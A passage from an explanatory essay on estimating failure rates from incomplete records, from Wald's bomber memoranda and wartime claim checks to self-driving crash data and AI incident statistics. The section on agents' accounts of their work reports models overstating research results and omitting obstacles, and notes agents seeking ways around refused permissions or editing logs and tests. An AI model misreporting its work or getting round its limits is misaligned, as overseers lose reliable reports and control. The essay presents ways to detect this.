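| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 52% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% |

Assuming that every hit is equally dangerous makes little difference to the estimated survival rate for one or two hits, but for five hits it raises the lowest possible rate from 9 to 45 percent. The 9 percent comes from an extreme case in which the first four hits never bring an aircraft down and all 20 lost aircraft go down on the fifth. In that case 22 aircraft took five hits and 2 survived, and 2/22 is 9 percent. This is implausible for real aircraft, but nothing in the records contradicts it.

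To narrow the range, the fourth memorandum adds an assumption about how quickly aircraft weaken. It supposes that an aircraft's chance of surviving each new hit is between 80 and 90 percent of its chance of surviving the previous one. With a slightly different set of numbers, in which 91 percent of aircraft return, this gives limits on both sides:

| Hits | Lowest chance of surviving them all | Highest chance |
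|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 97% |
| 2 | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 43% | 48% |
| 4 | 23% | 28% |
| 5 | 9% | 15% |

These ranges are much more useful, but an engineer has to supply the 80 and 90 percent figures. If the true figure were 95 percent, the real chance of survival could lie outside the ranges, and the engineer might not be able to tell from the counts of returning aircraft.

In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) regards this work as an early form of partial identification, a branch of statistics that reports the whole range of values consistent with the data and stated assumptions when they do not determine a single value. That seems right, since Wald shows how the range changes as he adds each assumption. The memoranda do not use sequential analysis, Wald's better-known wartime method for stopping a test early once the results are clear enough, although Fe calls it crucial to the aircraft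 work. Their equations do not depend on the order in which the data arrive.

### How much chance adds

The results so far do not account for chance. In the sixth memorandum, Wald asks how far chance could move the estimate in a sample of 500 aircraft. In his example, 475 aircraft return, 400 of them without a hit, and q is 0.850.

When the true q is used in the left side of the equation, the sum usually differs slightly from 1 − a₀ because slightly more or fewer aircraft return than expected. Wald calculates that this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the sum will fall within 0.024 of the expected 0.20 about 95 percent of the time. He therefore solves the equation again with 0.176 and 0.224 on the right, and gets 95 percent limits for q of 0.912 and 0.801. The 99 percent limits are 0.935 and 0.787.

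So a hit could be fatal anywhere from 9 to 20 percent of the time. The range is wide because only 25 of the 500 aircraft were lost. To halve its width, an air force would need data on about four times as many aircraft.

These limits account only for chance. They assume that every hit is equally dangerous and that hits caused all 25 losses. If engine trouble caused ten of the losses, the true q might well be outside the limits, and a larger sample would narrow the limits without correcting the error.

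Wald also points out that the equation can describe a single battle without probability. In that case, q is the share of hits that aircraft survived that day, and the equation gives it exactly if the share was the same for first hits, second hits and so on. Sampling error comes in when someone uses the result to predict the next battle. The same distinction applies to an AI developer, who may want to work out how many of last month's runs failed or predict how many will fail next month.

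### How the memoranda became a legend

In the popular version of the story, the US military wants to add armour to its bombers. The officers plan to put it on the fuselage, where the returning aircraft have most of their holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the bombers hit in the engines did not come back.

Casselman looked for evidence of this scene and found very little. Apart from the memoranda, he had a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, which briefly mentions the group's work on aircraft vulnerability twice without naming Wald. The memoranda are highly technical and do not describe any meeting with officers. Their numbers are made-up examples. Engines may feature so prominently in the legend because they are the most vulnerable part in the fifth memorandum's example.

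Casselman later withdrew some of his scepticism in a postscript, after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a second note by Wallis, a reply to comments on the memoir. In it, Wallis confirms that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits on returning aircraft. He credits Wald with seeing that hits on vulnerable parts would be under-represented on those aircraft, and with devising ways to estimate how vulnerable each part was. Wallis adds that Wald had good evidence for assuming that hits were spread evenly over the aircraft, the outside information his method needs.

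So the main part of the story is probably true, although this confirmation comes from a colleague writing more than 30 years later. Neither Wallis's note nor the memoranda record which bombers Wald studied, what he told anyone to do or whether anyone moved armour. The eighth memorandum says that results of this kind can serve as "guides for locating protective armor", but it does not recommend putting armour anywhere in particular, so Casselman is almost right that Wald says nothing about what the military should do.

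The well-known picture of an aircraft covered in red dots is much more recent. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to the web designer Cameron Moll, who put made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005 for talks on problem solving. The Wikipedia version shows a different aircraft and dates from 2016. Liu also found German training posters from 1943 that mark the wing between the inner engines as the most sensitive part of the American B-17 and B-24 bombers. The popular pictures have dots in that area, as if bombers regularly returned with damage there.

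The Americans had to estimate the damage to bombers that didn't return, but some of those bombers came down where the Germans could examine them. A German handbook from 1942 based its sketches of enemy aircraft partly on captured ones.

The memoranda were nearly lost. According to Casselman, Wallis found a box of the group's papers while moving house around 1980 and took it to Phil DePoy at CNA. DePoy thought most of it was not worth keeping, but he saved Wald's work and published it. Wald had died in an air crash in India in 1950, so he could not help settle the story. Some copies had circulated before the reprint, and CNA's notice about it records that analysts had used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

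### The same example with agent runs

Wald's equation could in principle apply to any process that sometimes destroys its own record. Suppose a developer starts 400 runs of an AI agent. The agent calls tools, such as a file search or a web browser, and some calls return errors. Usable logs survive from 380 runs: 320 with no tool errors, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 runs leave no usable log. These are Wald's numbers, so his equation gives the same answer, a 15 percent chance that each tool error ends the run and loses its log. About 80 runs would have had at least one error, but only 60 of them appear in the logs.

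The calculation is correct if Wald's assumptions hold, but several of them are much less plausible for software than for bombers. The table shows how the answer changes in a few hypothetical cases, all with the same 380 logs.

| What actually happened | Chance that an error ends the run without a log |
|---|---|
| Wald's assumptions hold | 15% |
| 10 of the 20 missing runs vanished for unrelated reasons | 8% |
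| All 20 vanished for unrelated reasons | 0% |
| All the errors in a run came from one fault, which had one chance to end it | 25% per fault |
| 40 of the 320 "error-free" runs had one error that the log missed | 12% |

Runs can be lost for many reasons unrelated to tool errors, such as a user closing a laptop, a server restarting, or a job reaching its time limit. It was reasonable to blame most bomber losses over a heavily defended target on enemy fire, even though bombers also had accidents. Even an agent that wipes its own log may do so without a tool error, since the command can succeed. The developer could estimate the background rate of loss from similar runs that use no tools. If 10 of the 400 runs would have been lost anyway, the right side of the equation (in runs) falls from 80 to 70, and the estimated danger of an error drops by almost half.

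Tool errors also tend to cluster. If a website is down, an agent may try it five times and log five errors from one fault. Wald's method treats these as five separate dangers, each of which could have ended the run. The equation still holds if some runs have many errors and others none, as long as the dangers are separate. In the extreme case, where every run with errors had only one fault, losing 20 of 80 such runs implies a 25 percent chance of loss per fault.

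Wald's bounds may also fail here. They assume that later hits are at least as dangerous as earlier ones, which is reasonable for a damaged wing. But some agents recover from errors better than others, and these are more likely to survive a first error, so a second error may be less dangerous on average. If all 20 lost runs ended at their first error, the chance of surviving a first error was 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, well below the 85 percent minimum that Wald's reasoning gives.

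Logging causes a different problem, because a missing record does not always mean a failed run. When a bomber failed to return, the air force lost both the aircraft and the evidence. An agent, however, may finish its task properly while the logging service is down. It may also fail badly and leave a complete log, in which case the run is among the 380. Wald's q would then measure how often records survive, not how often agents succeed.

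The log may also be missing its last few lines. If the program holds them in memory and crashes before writing them to disk, the error that ended the run is the one most likely to be lost. Classifying such a run as having no errors would be like counting a wrecked aircraft as undamaged. Even a partly readable log would make the fatal error look rarer than it was.

Wald's negative result also applies to different kinds of AI error. Suppose that permission errors make up a tenth of the errors in the surviving logs. Such errors may be rare, or they may be common but usually end the run. The developer cannot tell which from the surviving logs alone and needs outside information, which can come from planted failures, the AI counterpart of test firing.

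All of this assumes that the developer knows how many runs began, as Wald always knew how many aircraft had gone out. If people run an agent on their own machines and choose when to send in logs, the developer may have the 380 logs without knowing that 400 runs began. Those logs would be consistent with a 95 percent chance of surviving each error if about 6 runs were missing, and with a 70 percent chance if 58 were.

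## Checking reports against an independent record

Wald could take the holes in a returning aircraft as facts. Most deployment data are less reliable because they are reports of events, produced by a person or a program. To measure how inaccurate these reports are, an analyst needs a second record of the same events that does not depend on the reporter's judgement.

1. Pick a record that the reporter did not write and could not change, such as camera film or a log kept by a separate program.
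2. Match individual cases instead of comparing totals. If users report 100 failures and a log shows 100, the totals agree perfectly even if only 60 of the failures are the same ones. In that case the log fails to confirm 40 reports, and 40 logged failures went unreported.
3. Search in both directions. Looking up each report in the record exposes false reports, and looking for a report of each recorded failure exposes omissions.
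4. Calculate the gap separately for each type of failure, because reporters are often much more reliable about some types than others.

The second record has gaps too. If it misses the same failures as the reports, the two will agree and both will be wrong. The analyst should therefore trace how failures reach the second record as carefully as how they reach the reports.

### Bomber crews and their cameras

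In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare the claims of British bomber crews with photographs taken from their aircraft. Butt examined 633 target photographs from night raids in June and July. His conclusions, quoted on Fandom's wiki page *Butt Report*, began to circulate on 18 August. They cover only aircraft whose crews were recorded as having attacked the target.

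| Target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |

If 100 crews reported attacking a target in the Ruhr, the overall rate would give an estimate of 33 that came within five miles, but the rate for the Ruhr would give 10. For a French port, the overall rate would again give 33, when the rate for those ports would give 67. These rates cover only crews that reported attacking the target. Many crews did not claim to have reached it, and only about one in five of all the aircraft sent out came within five miles.

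Butt's check covered only aircraft that carried a working camera and came home. Analysts could place a photograph only if it showed recognisable ground, so crews that bombed through thick cloud may have dropped out, and they were probably among the least accurate. A photograph also shows what was under the aircraft at one moment, not where each bomb landed. The five-mile standard was also generous, since a circle of that radius covers almost 80 square miles. The cloud and the generous standard both make the bombing look better than it was, so they strengthen Butt's conclusion. If squadrons tended to give cameras to their weaker crews, that would weaken it.

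### Tank claims at Mortain

On 7 August 1944 German armour attacked near Mortain, in Normandy, to cut off the American forces that had broken out of the beachhead. British Typhoon fighter-bombers armed with rockets flew 294 sorties against the attack that day, and American aircraft flew about 200. Over four days the pilots claimed to have destroyed 301 vehicles.

The Germans then withdrew, which allowed British army and air force research teams to search the ground. Working separately between 12 and 20 August, the teams tried to establish what had destroyed each vehicle. Their results appear in the Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946).

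| | Pilots' claims | Wrecks traced to air weapons | The same, plus every unexplained wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 153 | 21 | 36 |
| Other vehicles | 148 | 12 | 38 |
| **Total** | **301** | **33** | **74** |

The investigators concluded that the claims were about four times too high if the pilots were credited with every wreck that nobody could explain. They thought it most unlikely that the pilots had destroyed all of these, since ground forces had also fought fiercely in the area. Compared with only the wrecks that the investigators traced to air weapons, the claims were nine times too high.

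The pilots may have believed their claims. In a later survey of the German retreat, the same army section pointed out that a pilot usually could not tell from the air whether a vehicle was already out of action, unless it was burning or moving in traffic. Two pilots could also attack the same tank and each claim it.

The survey also found losses that the pilots had not claimed. Some German crews had abandoned or destroyed their own vehicles under air attack. One Panther tank had no visible damage, and its fuel, engine, tracks and gun were all in order. The investigators could not count such a tank as a pilot's kill, but the Germans had still lost it. The investigators concluded that the attacks had a considerable effect on the failed German offensive. If they had only checked the pilots' claims and found most of them false, they might have decided that the attacks had achieved little.

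The Royal Air Force disputed the findings, and the argument went on for a long time. One possible objection is that the Germans had towed wrecks away before the search. For the pilots' claims to be correct, the Germans would have had to remove 227 wrecks, even if every unexplained wreck were credited to the pilots. The investigators replied that German recovery units were already leaving Normandy. The pilots had also claimed 43 more tanks as "probably destroyed" and 56 as damaged, which would have kept the recovery crews busy. This is a strong argument that towing doesn't explain a gap of that size, though the Germans may well have removed some wrecks.

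The teams could also have overlooked vehicles. One investigator flew low over the battlefield to plot wrecks, but according to the section's own history the experiment was not a great success. Why each vehicle was lost is less certain than the count. A rocket hole proves that a rocket hit the vehicle, but the crew may have abandoned it hours earlier, in which case even the figure of 33 overstates what the aircraft achieved. Because the teams compared only totals, they could tell how many claims were wrong but not which ones.

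### A news database against compulsory reports

Abraham and colleagues did a similar check on the AI Incident Database. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The researchers compared these reports, month by month, with the self-driving incidents in the database. They count 85 months of overlap, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

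The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions. Journalists don't write about minor collisions, so the database was expected to have fewer. Its count could still be useful if it rose and fell with the DMV's, but it hardly did. The correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they moved in perfect step and 0 if they had no linear relationship, was 0.123. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was then 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

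They then applied the same rules to each series to sort every month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two series put a month in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, or in 13 of the 85 months. Some agreement would occur by luck. Given how often each phase came up in each series, the researchers expected 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the possible improvement over luck a comparison achieves:

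**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here κ is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so the database series achieved about 6 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

However, the two series could agree in at most 39 of the 85 months, or 46 percent. The database had no incident in the other 46 months, so those went into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". No DMV month fell into that phase, because at least one company reported a collision every month. Within the 39 months, the series agreed 33 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be roughly 21 percent if the DMV phases were distributed in those months as they were over the whole period. That makes κ about 0.15, which is better but still poor.

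The two records also differed in scope. The database series included crashes of Teslas, which a human driver was supposed to supervise, and a few incidents outside California. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from this difference rather than from missing reports. Matching individual crashes across the two records would have shown how much of it does.

An algorithm that detects lasting shifts in level found five change points in the DMV series and three in the database. Both had change points in February 2021 and November 2024. The DMV series also had change points in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 that did not appear in the database. The researchers link these to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

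Abraham and colleagues reply that people who know the field can learn more from the same reports. They set aside the Tesla incidents, read the rest and picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the October 2023 crash that took Cruise off the road. They argue that the last two match the most important shifts in the DMV record. They write in their conference abstract that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

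The evidence for this is weak. The experts were the researchers themselves, who had the DMV results and knew what had happened to Cruise. Their two dates fall six months and two months after the nearest DMV change points. If a six-month gap counts as a match, about three-quarters of the months in the period match one of the five change points, so two random dates would both match more than half the time. The reading also missed the other three DMV change points. The researchers acknowledge that it detects changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

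Experts may still be able to do what the researchers hope. A fair test would give the reports to people who had not seen the DMV figures, ask them for dates, and set in advance how close a date must be to count as correct. Most kinds of AI failure, including the deepfakes the same paper studies, have no compulsory record for such a test. The poor result for cars is a reason to distrust the database's monthly trends for those failures too.

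Compulsory records can also be wrong, because companies write them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a federal consent order with Cruise, which had failed to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian.

### Crashes that human drivers never report

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers raises the opposite problem, because crashes of self-driving cars are recorded more fully. From 2021 until June 2025, American companies had to report even very minor collisions of their self-driving cars to the federal road safety regulator. The regulator then set minimum damage thresholds close to those for police reports. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, as do a third of those that cause injury, partly because drivers want to avoid a higher insurance bill.

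Teoh and his co-authors, who work with the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), show how much this matters. They removed duplicate reports, crashes off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving. That left 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars crashed 83 percent more often than human drivers did.

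The researchers then read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They kept 64 of the 372, including the doubtful cases. Waymo's rate fell to 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate. This result depends heavily on the 308 crashes they excluded.

Press accounts of this step differ because they describe different stages of the study. Axios reports that the researchers discarded roughly 25 percent of the crashes, while Jalopnik complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that less than a quarter of the data was usable. The researchers first excluded about 25 percent of all companies' crashes as irrelevant, for example because they happened in a car park, and then judged 78 percent of the remaining 736 too minor to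 report.

Jalopnik's suspicion is reasonable, since the judgement is subjective and companies had redacted many of the descriptions. But Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if people would have reported 139, or 45 percent, of the 308 crashes the readers discarded. The study provides a rough check on this, because the federal data often include whether police were involved. Across all companies, 16 percent of the crashes that the readers judged too minor had some police involvement. Adding 16 percent of the 308 back to Waymo's total gives about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate. So Waymo's rate looks lower than the human one, but how much lower depends on the readers' judgements.

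Teoh and colleagues describe several other ways to adjust for the difference in reporting. Each relies on a different assumption.

| Adjustment | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total | Crashes that people hide resemble the minor ones that companies report | The estimate may be wrong for a particular city |
| Discard self-driving crashes that a person would not report | Readers can judge this from a short description | The judgement is subjective |
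| Compare only severe crashes, such as those that set off an airbag | People report nearly all of these | Few cases remain |
| Use insurance claims or cars fitted with recording equipment | The drivers covered are comparable | The data are scarce or limited to certain times and places |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles. It estimates unreported human crashes and analyzes severe crashes separately. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than among human drivers. Waymo has since published data on more than 220 million miles, though Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more evaluations from outside the company.

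Researchers also disagree about whether police reports are a good enough record of human crashes. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons with police data on its safety website in September 2025, though the figures can still be downloaded. It explained that California's police data systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. Ten months later, the IIHS study used police data for its main result.

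The study's own figures support Waymo's complaint. In Phoenix, 29 percent of police-reported human crashes caused an injury, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles and 53 percent in San Francisco. San Francisco's share is probably higher because many minor crashes there are missing from the police data, not because its crashes are so much more violent. This is partly because California's threshold for a report is $1,000 of damage, while Arizona's is $300. The missing crashes would make human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 percent below theirs, compared with 76 percent below human drivers' in Phoenix. For crashes with injuries, which people report more often, the reductions in the two cities are much closer, at 76 and 81 percent.

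Injury rates also have a drawback, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty, so a low injury rate partly reflects the missing passengers. Fewer injuries benefit the public whatever the reason, but they do not show that the car drives better.

Because so many of the choices are debatable, it makes sense to repeat the comparison under more than one of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types using low and high estimates of the share of crashes that would reach the police, for both self-driving and human crashes. This is more informative than a single adjusted figure because readers can see how much the result changes.

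The same imbalance can arise when someone compares an AI system with the people it replaces. A hospital may log every correction to an AI-written note, but learn of a doctor's mistake only when a colleague mentions it. The raw counts would then make the AI look worse even if it made fewer mistakes.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did, and users often read nothing else. Like pilots' reports of destroyed tanks, these summaries are claims that can include successes that did not happen and leave out things that did.

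*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a case of the first kind of error. Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but the models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the gains. A company that asked an agent to research a question with no known answer and read only the write-up would have much less reason to doubt it.

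OpenAI reported the second kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In two of its tests, the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

The two errors require different searches. A developer can catch an overstated result by testing each claim in the summary, for example by running the code again. To find an obstacle that the summary omits, the developer has to start from a log of what happened and check whether the summary mentions each obstacle recorded there, just as the investigators at Mortain had to walk the ground to find tanks that no pilot had claimed.

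The log should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent. If the agent can edit the log or the tests, the record is not independent, so the developer should rerun the tests from a clean copy. A second model that receives only the summary cannot check it independently. It can be useful if it also receives the log, although two similar models may overlook the same mistake.

Suppose a developer picks 500 runs at random, 100 of which met an obstacle, and compares each run's summary with its log.

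| Obstacle in the log | Runs | Summaries that mention it | Share mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Permission refused | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **60%** |

The next month the developer has only the summaries, and counts 70 missing files and 10 refused permissions in them. Dividing each count by the reporting rate for that type of failure, 70 percent for missing files and 20 percent for refused permissions, gives estimates of 100 and 50. Dividing both by the overall rate of 60 percent would give 117 and 17, so the developer would miss about two-thirds of the refusals. An agent is also most likely to have looked for a way around its limits in the runs where it was refused permission.

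The estimate of 50 is rough because it depends on only 20 runs. The true share could be anywhere from 8 to 42 percent, which would put the number of refusals between 24 and 124. Checking more runs with refused permissions would narrow the range. The shares can also change whenever the developer updates the model or its instructions, as happened in OpenAI's tests, so last month's correction may be wrong for a new version.

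Some errors don't appear in the log either. If an agent opens an outdated file by mistake, the software records a successful read. Neither the summary nor the log shows a problem, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. To find it, someone has to check the finished work against the correct file.

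## Dividing failures by use

Even with an accurate count of failures, an analyst has to divide by exposure to tell whether a system is becoming more dangerous.

### Choosing a measure of use

The best unit of exposure is one opportunity for the failure. A self-driving car can crash on any mile, so crashes per mile is a sensible rate. An agent can delete a user's files only in runs where it has permission to change them. In this hypothetical example, the choice between all runs and runs with permission reverses the conclusion:

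| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly deleted files | 20 | 40 | ×2 |
| All runs | 100,000 | 300,000 | ×3 |
| Runs with permission to change files | 10,000 | 15,000 | ×1.5 |
| Deletions per 1,000 runs | 0.20 | 0.13 | Down by a third |
| Deletions per 1,000 runs with permission | 2.0 | 2.7 | Up by a third |

Most of the extra runs in April could not have deleted anything. They make the agent look safer, although it has become more dangerous wherever it can do damage. Other failures have similar traps:

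| Failure | Suitable measure | Measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations in which a user raises self-harm | All conversations, most of which are about something else |
| A false figure in a document | Figures the system writes | Documents, if they are getting longer |
| Facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest | Police searches | Police forces that own the software |
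| A deepfake investment scam | Scam attempts | Internet users |

Two reasonable measures of use can produce opposite trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's moderation activity with the number of messages sent to ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2025, the moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation per message fell by about 12 percent. But average weekly users grew only by a factor of about 2.6, judging by figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, so moderation per user nearly doubled. Both results can be true because the average user sent more than twice as many messages. Neither is a clean measure of harm, since OpenAI may also have become better at finding violations.

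Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, are a worse denominator for most failures. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens to reason its way to the same answers, its failures per token drop by 90 percent with no improvement for the user.

Nobody can count the opportunities for some failures. Anyone can run deepfake software at home, for example, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every two years. This estimate tracks interest in the tools, but it can miss heavy use, because a single user who gave one star could make ten thousand fakes.

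### Asking a precise question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging whether a failure is getting worse. It starts with a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?"

The analyst then estimates harm (the number of risk events) and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

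1. Read the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. If no such source exists, combine partial sources into an estimate.
3. If those are too weak, ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Incident databases supply a lower bound on harm, because the true number can't be smaller than the number already on record. Dividing harm by exposure gives the failure rate, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

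| | Failure rate rising | Failure rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: monitor closely |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue the current strategy |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels leave out scale, so a "mitigating" failure can still harm more people every year. For example, reported self-driving car crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

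Comparing two periods has an advantage over estimating a single rate. If the sources miss 90 percent of failures in both years, the totals are far too low, but the relative change between them is correct. The advantage disappears if the sources miss 90 percent in one year and 80 percent in the next.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case in the paper concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of them, per calendar year, the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes this number, so the researchers combined partial sources:

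1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the other months by assuming steady growth.
2. About 18 percent of ChatGPT's users were in the US, and its share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75 to 60 percent. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
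3. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot, this gave 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60 percent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

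| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | ×0.55 |

The rate fell by almost half while the total rose by two-thirds, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

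The fall in the rate comes entirely from step 4. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the assumed share of undesired responses, then divided the result by the number of conversations. The 0.60 for 2024 is therefore the assumed share, and the 0.33 is an average of 60, 20 and 8 percent, weighted by chatbot use in each part of 2025.

Those percentages are probably far too high for ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company chose test cases likely to provoke bad responses, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". So the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high as well. The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated every model's error rate by the same factor. Some evidence supports this for the October update. OpenAI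 estimates that undesired responses about self-harm fell by 65 percent in real use, close to the assumed 60 percent fall (from 20 to 8 percent).

The evidence for the larger change, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is weaker. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult self-harm conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while the assumed percentages imply 87 percent fewer. If the clinicians' figure applied from August onwards, the rate for 2025 would still fall, but to about 0.43 instead of 0.33.

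The most doubtful assumption is that every provider's chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this matters more as ChatGPT's share shrinks, and that Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. They also point to companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. If the other chatbots had simply stayed at 60 percent throughout, the overall rate would still have fallen, to about 0.42. But suppose that the true rates for ChatGPT were a tenth of the assumed ones and that the other chatbots were much worse:

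| Hypothetical case | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's share of relevant conversations | 75% | 65% |
| Undesired responses, ChatGPT | 6% | 3.3% |
| Undesired responses, other chatbots | 30% | 30% |
| **Undesired responses overall** | **12.0%** | **12.6%** |

ChatGPT improves and no other chatbot gets worse, yet the overall failure rate rises because a larger share of conversations takes place on the worse systems. If the small rise were real, the trajectory would be "escalating". Figures from two or three other providers would help answer the question more than a better estimate of how many people use ChatGPT.

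Mengesha and colleagues tried to quantify their uncertainty. They treated each harm estimate as accurate to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate as accurate to within a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from these ranges. They classified 58.6 percent of the draws as "mitigating", 31.6 percent as "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent as "escalating".

With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82 percent of draws and rises in about 14 percent. The classifier subtracts the 14 from the 82 to penalise disagreement about the direction, divides the resulting 68 percent between "mitigating" and "escalating", and labels the rest "unclassifiable", so 58.6 percent is not the probability that the rate fell. The factors of 2 and 1.5 are also rough judgements. With a factor of 3 for harm, "unclassifiable" would get 49 percent and "mitigating" only 39. The draws also treat harm and exposure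 as independent, but the researchers calculated one from the other, so an error in the number of users would largely cancel out of the rate.

The annual totals also don't show a reversal within 2025. Applying the same four steps to each month gives about 130,000 undesired responses in January 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 in December 2025. On these assumptions, the monthly total had returned to its level of two years earlier, even though the annual total had risen. The researchers note that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

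### What counts as one failure

In the same case, the numerator depends heavily on whether it counts database entries or instances of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for a lower bound and to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described. The search found 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated instances of harm totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

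Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, and three concerned safety tests. The other three were composite stories about a general pattern, and two of these produced almost the whole increase. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other was almost certainly the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title begins "At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots" and which has only one news report. That report, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), describes some chatbots that encourage self-harm, but its figure of 10,000 counts chatbots advertised as sexualised characters who appear to be minors. These are chatbots rather than conversations, and most are not about self-harm, so 10,014 is not a valid "lower bound" for any quantity in the question. It did not affect the result because the main estimate was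 4 million. If the main estimate had been 8,000, it would have pushed harm above 10,000.

The growth in harm from 2024 to 2025 could be almost anything, depending on what one counts:

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | ×6 |
| Instances of harm in those entries, low estimate | 2 | 10,014 | ×5,007 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | ×10 |
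| Separate individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 | ×3 |
| Estimated undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |

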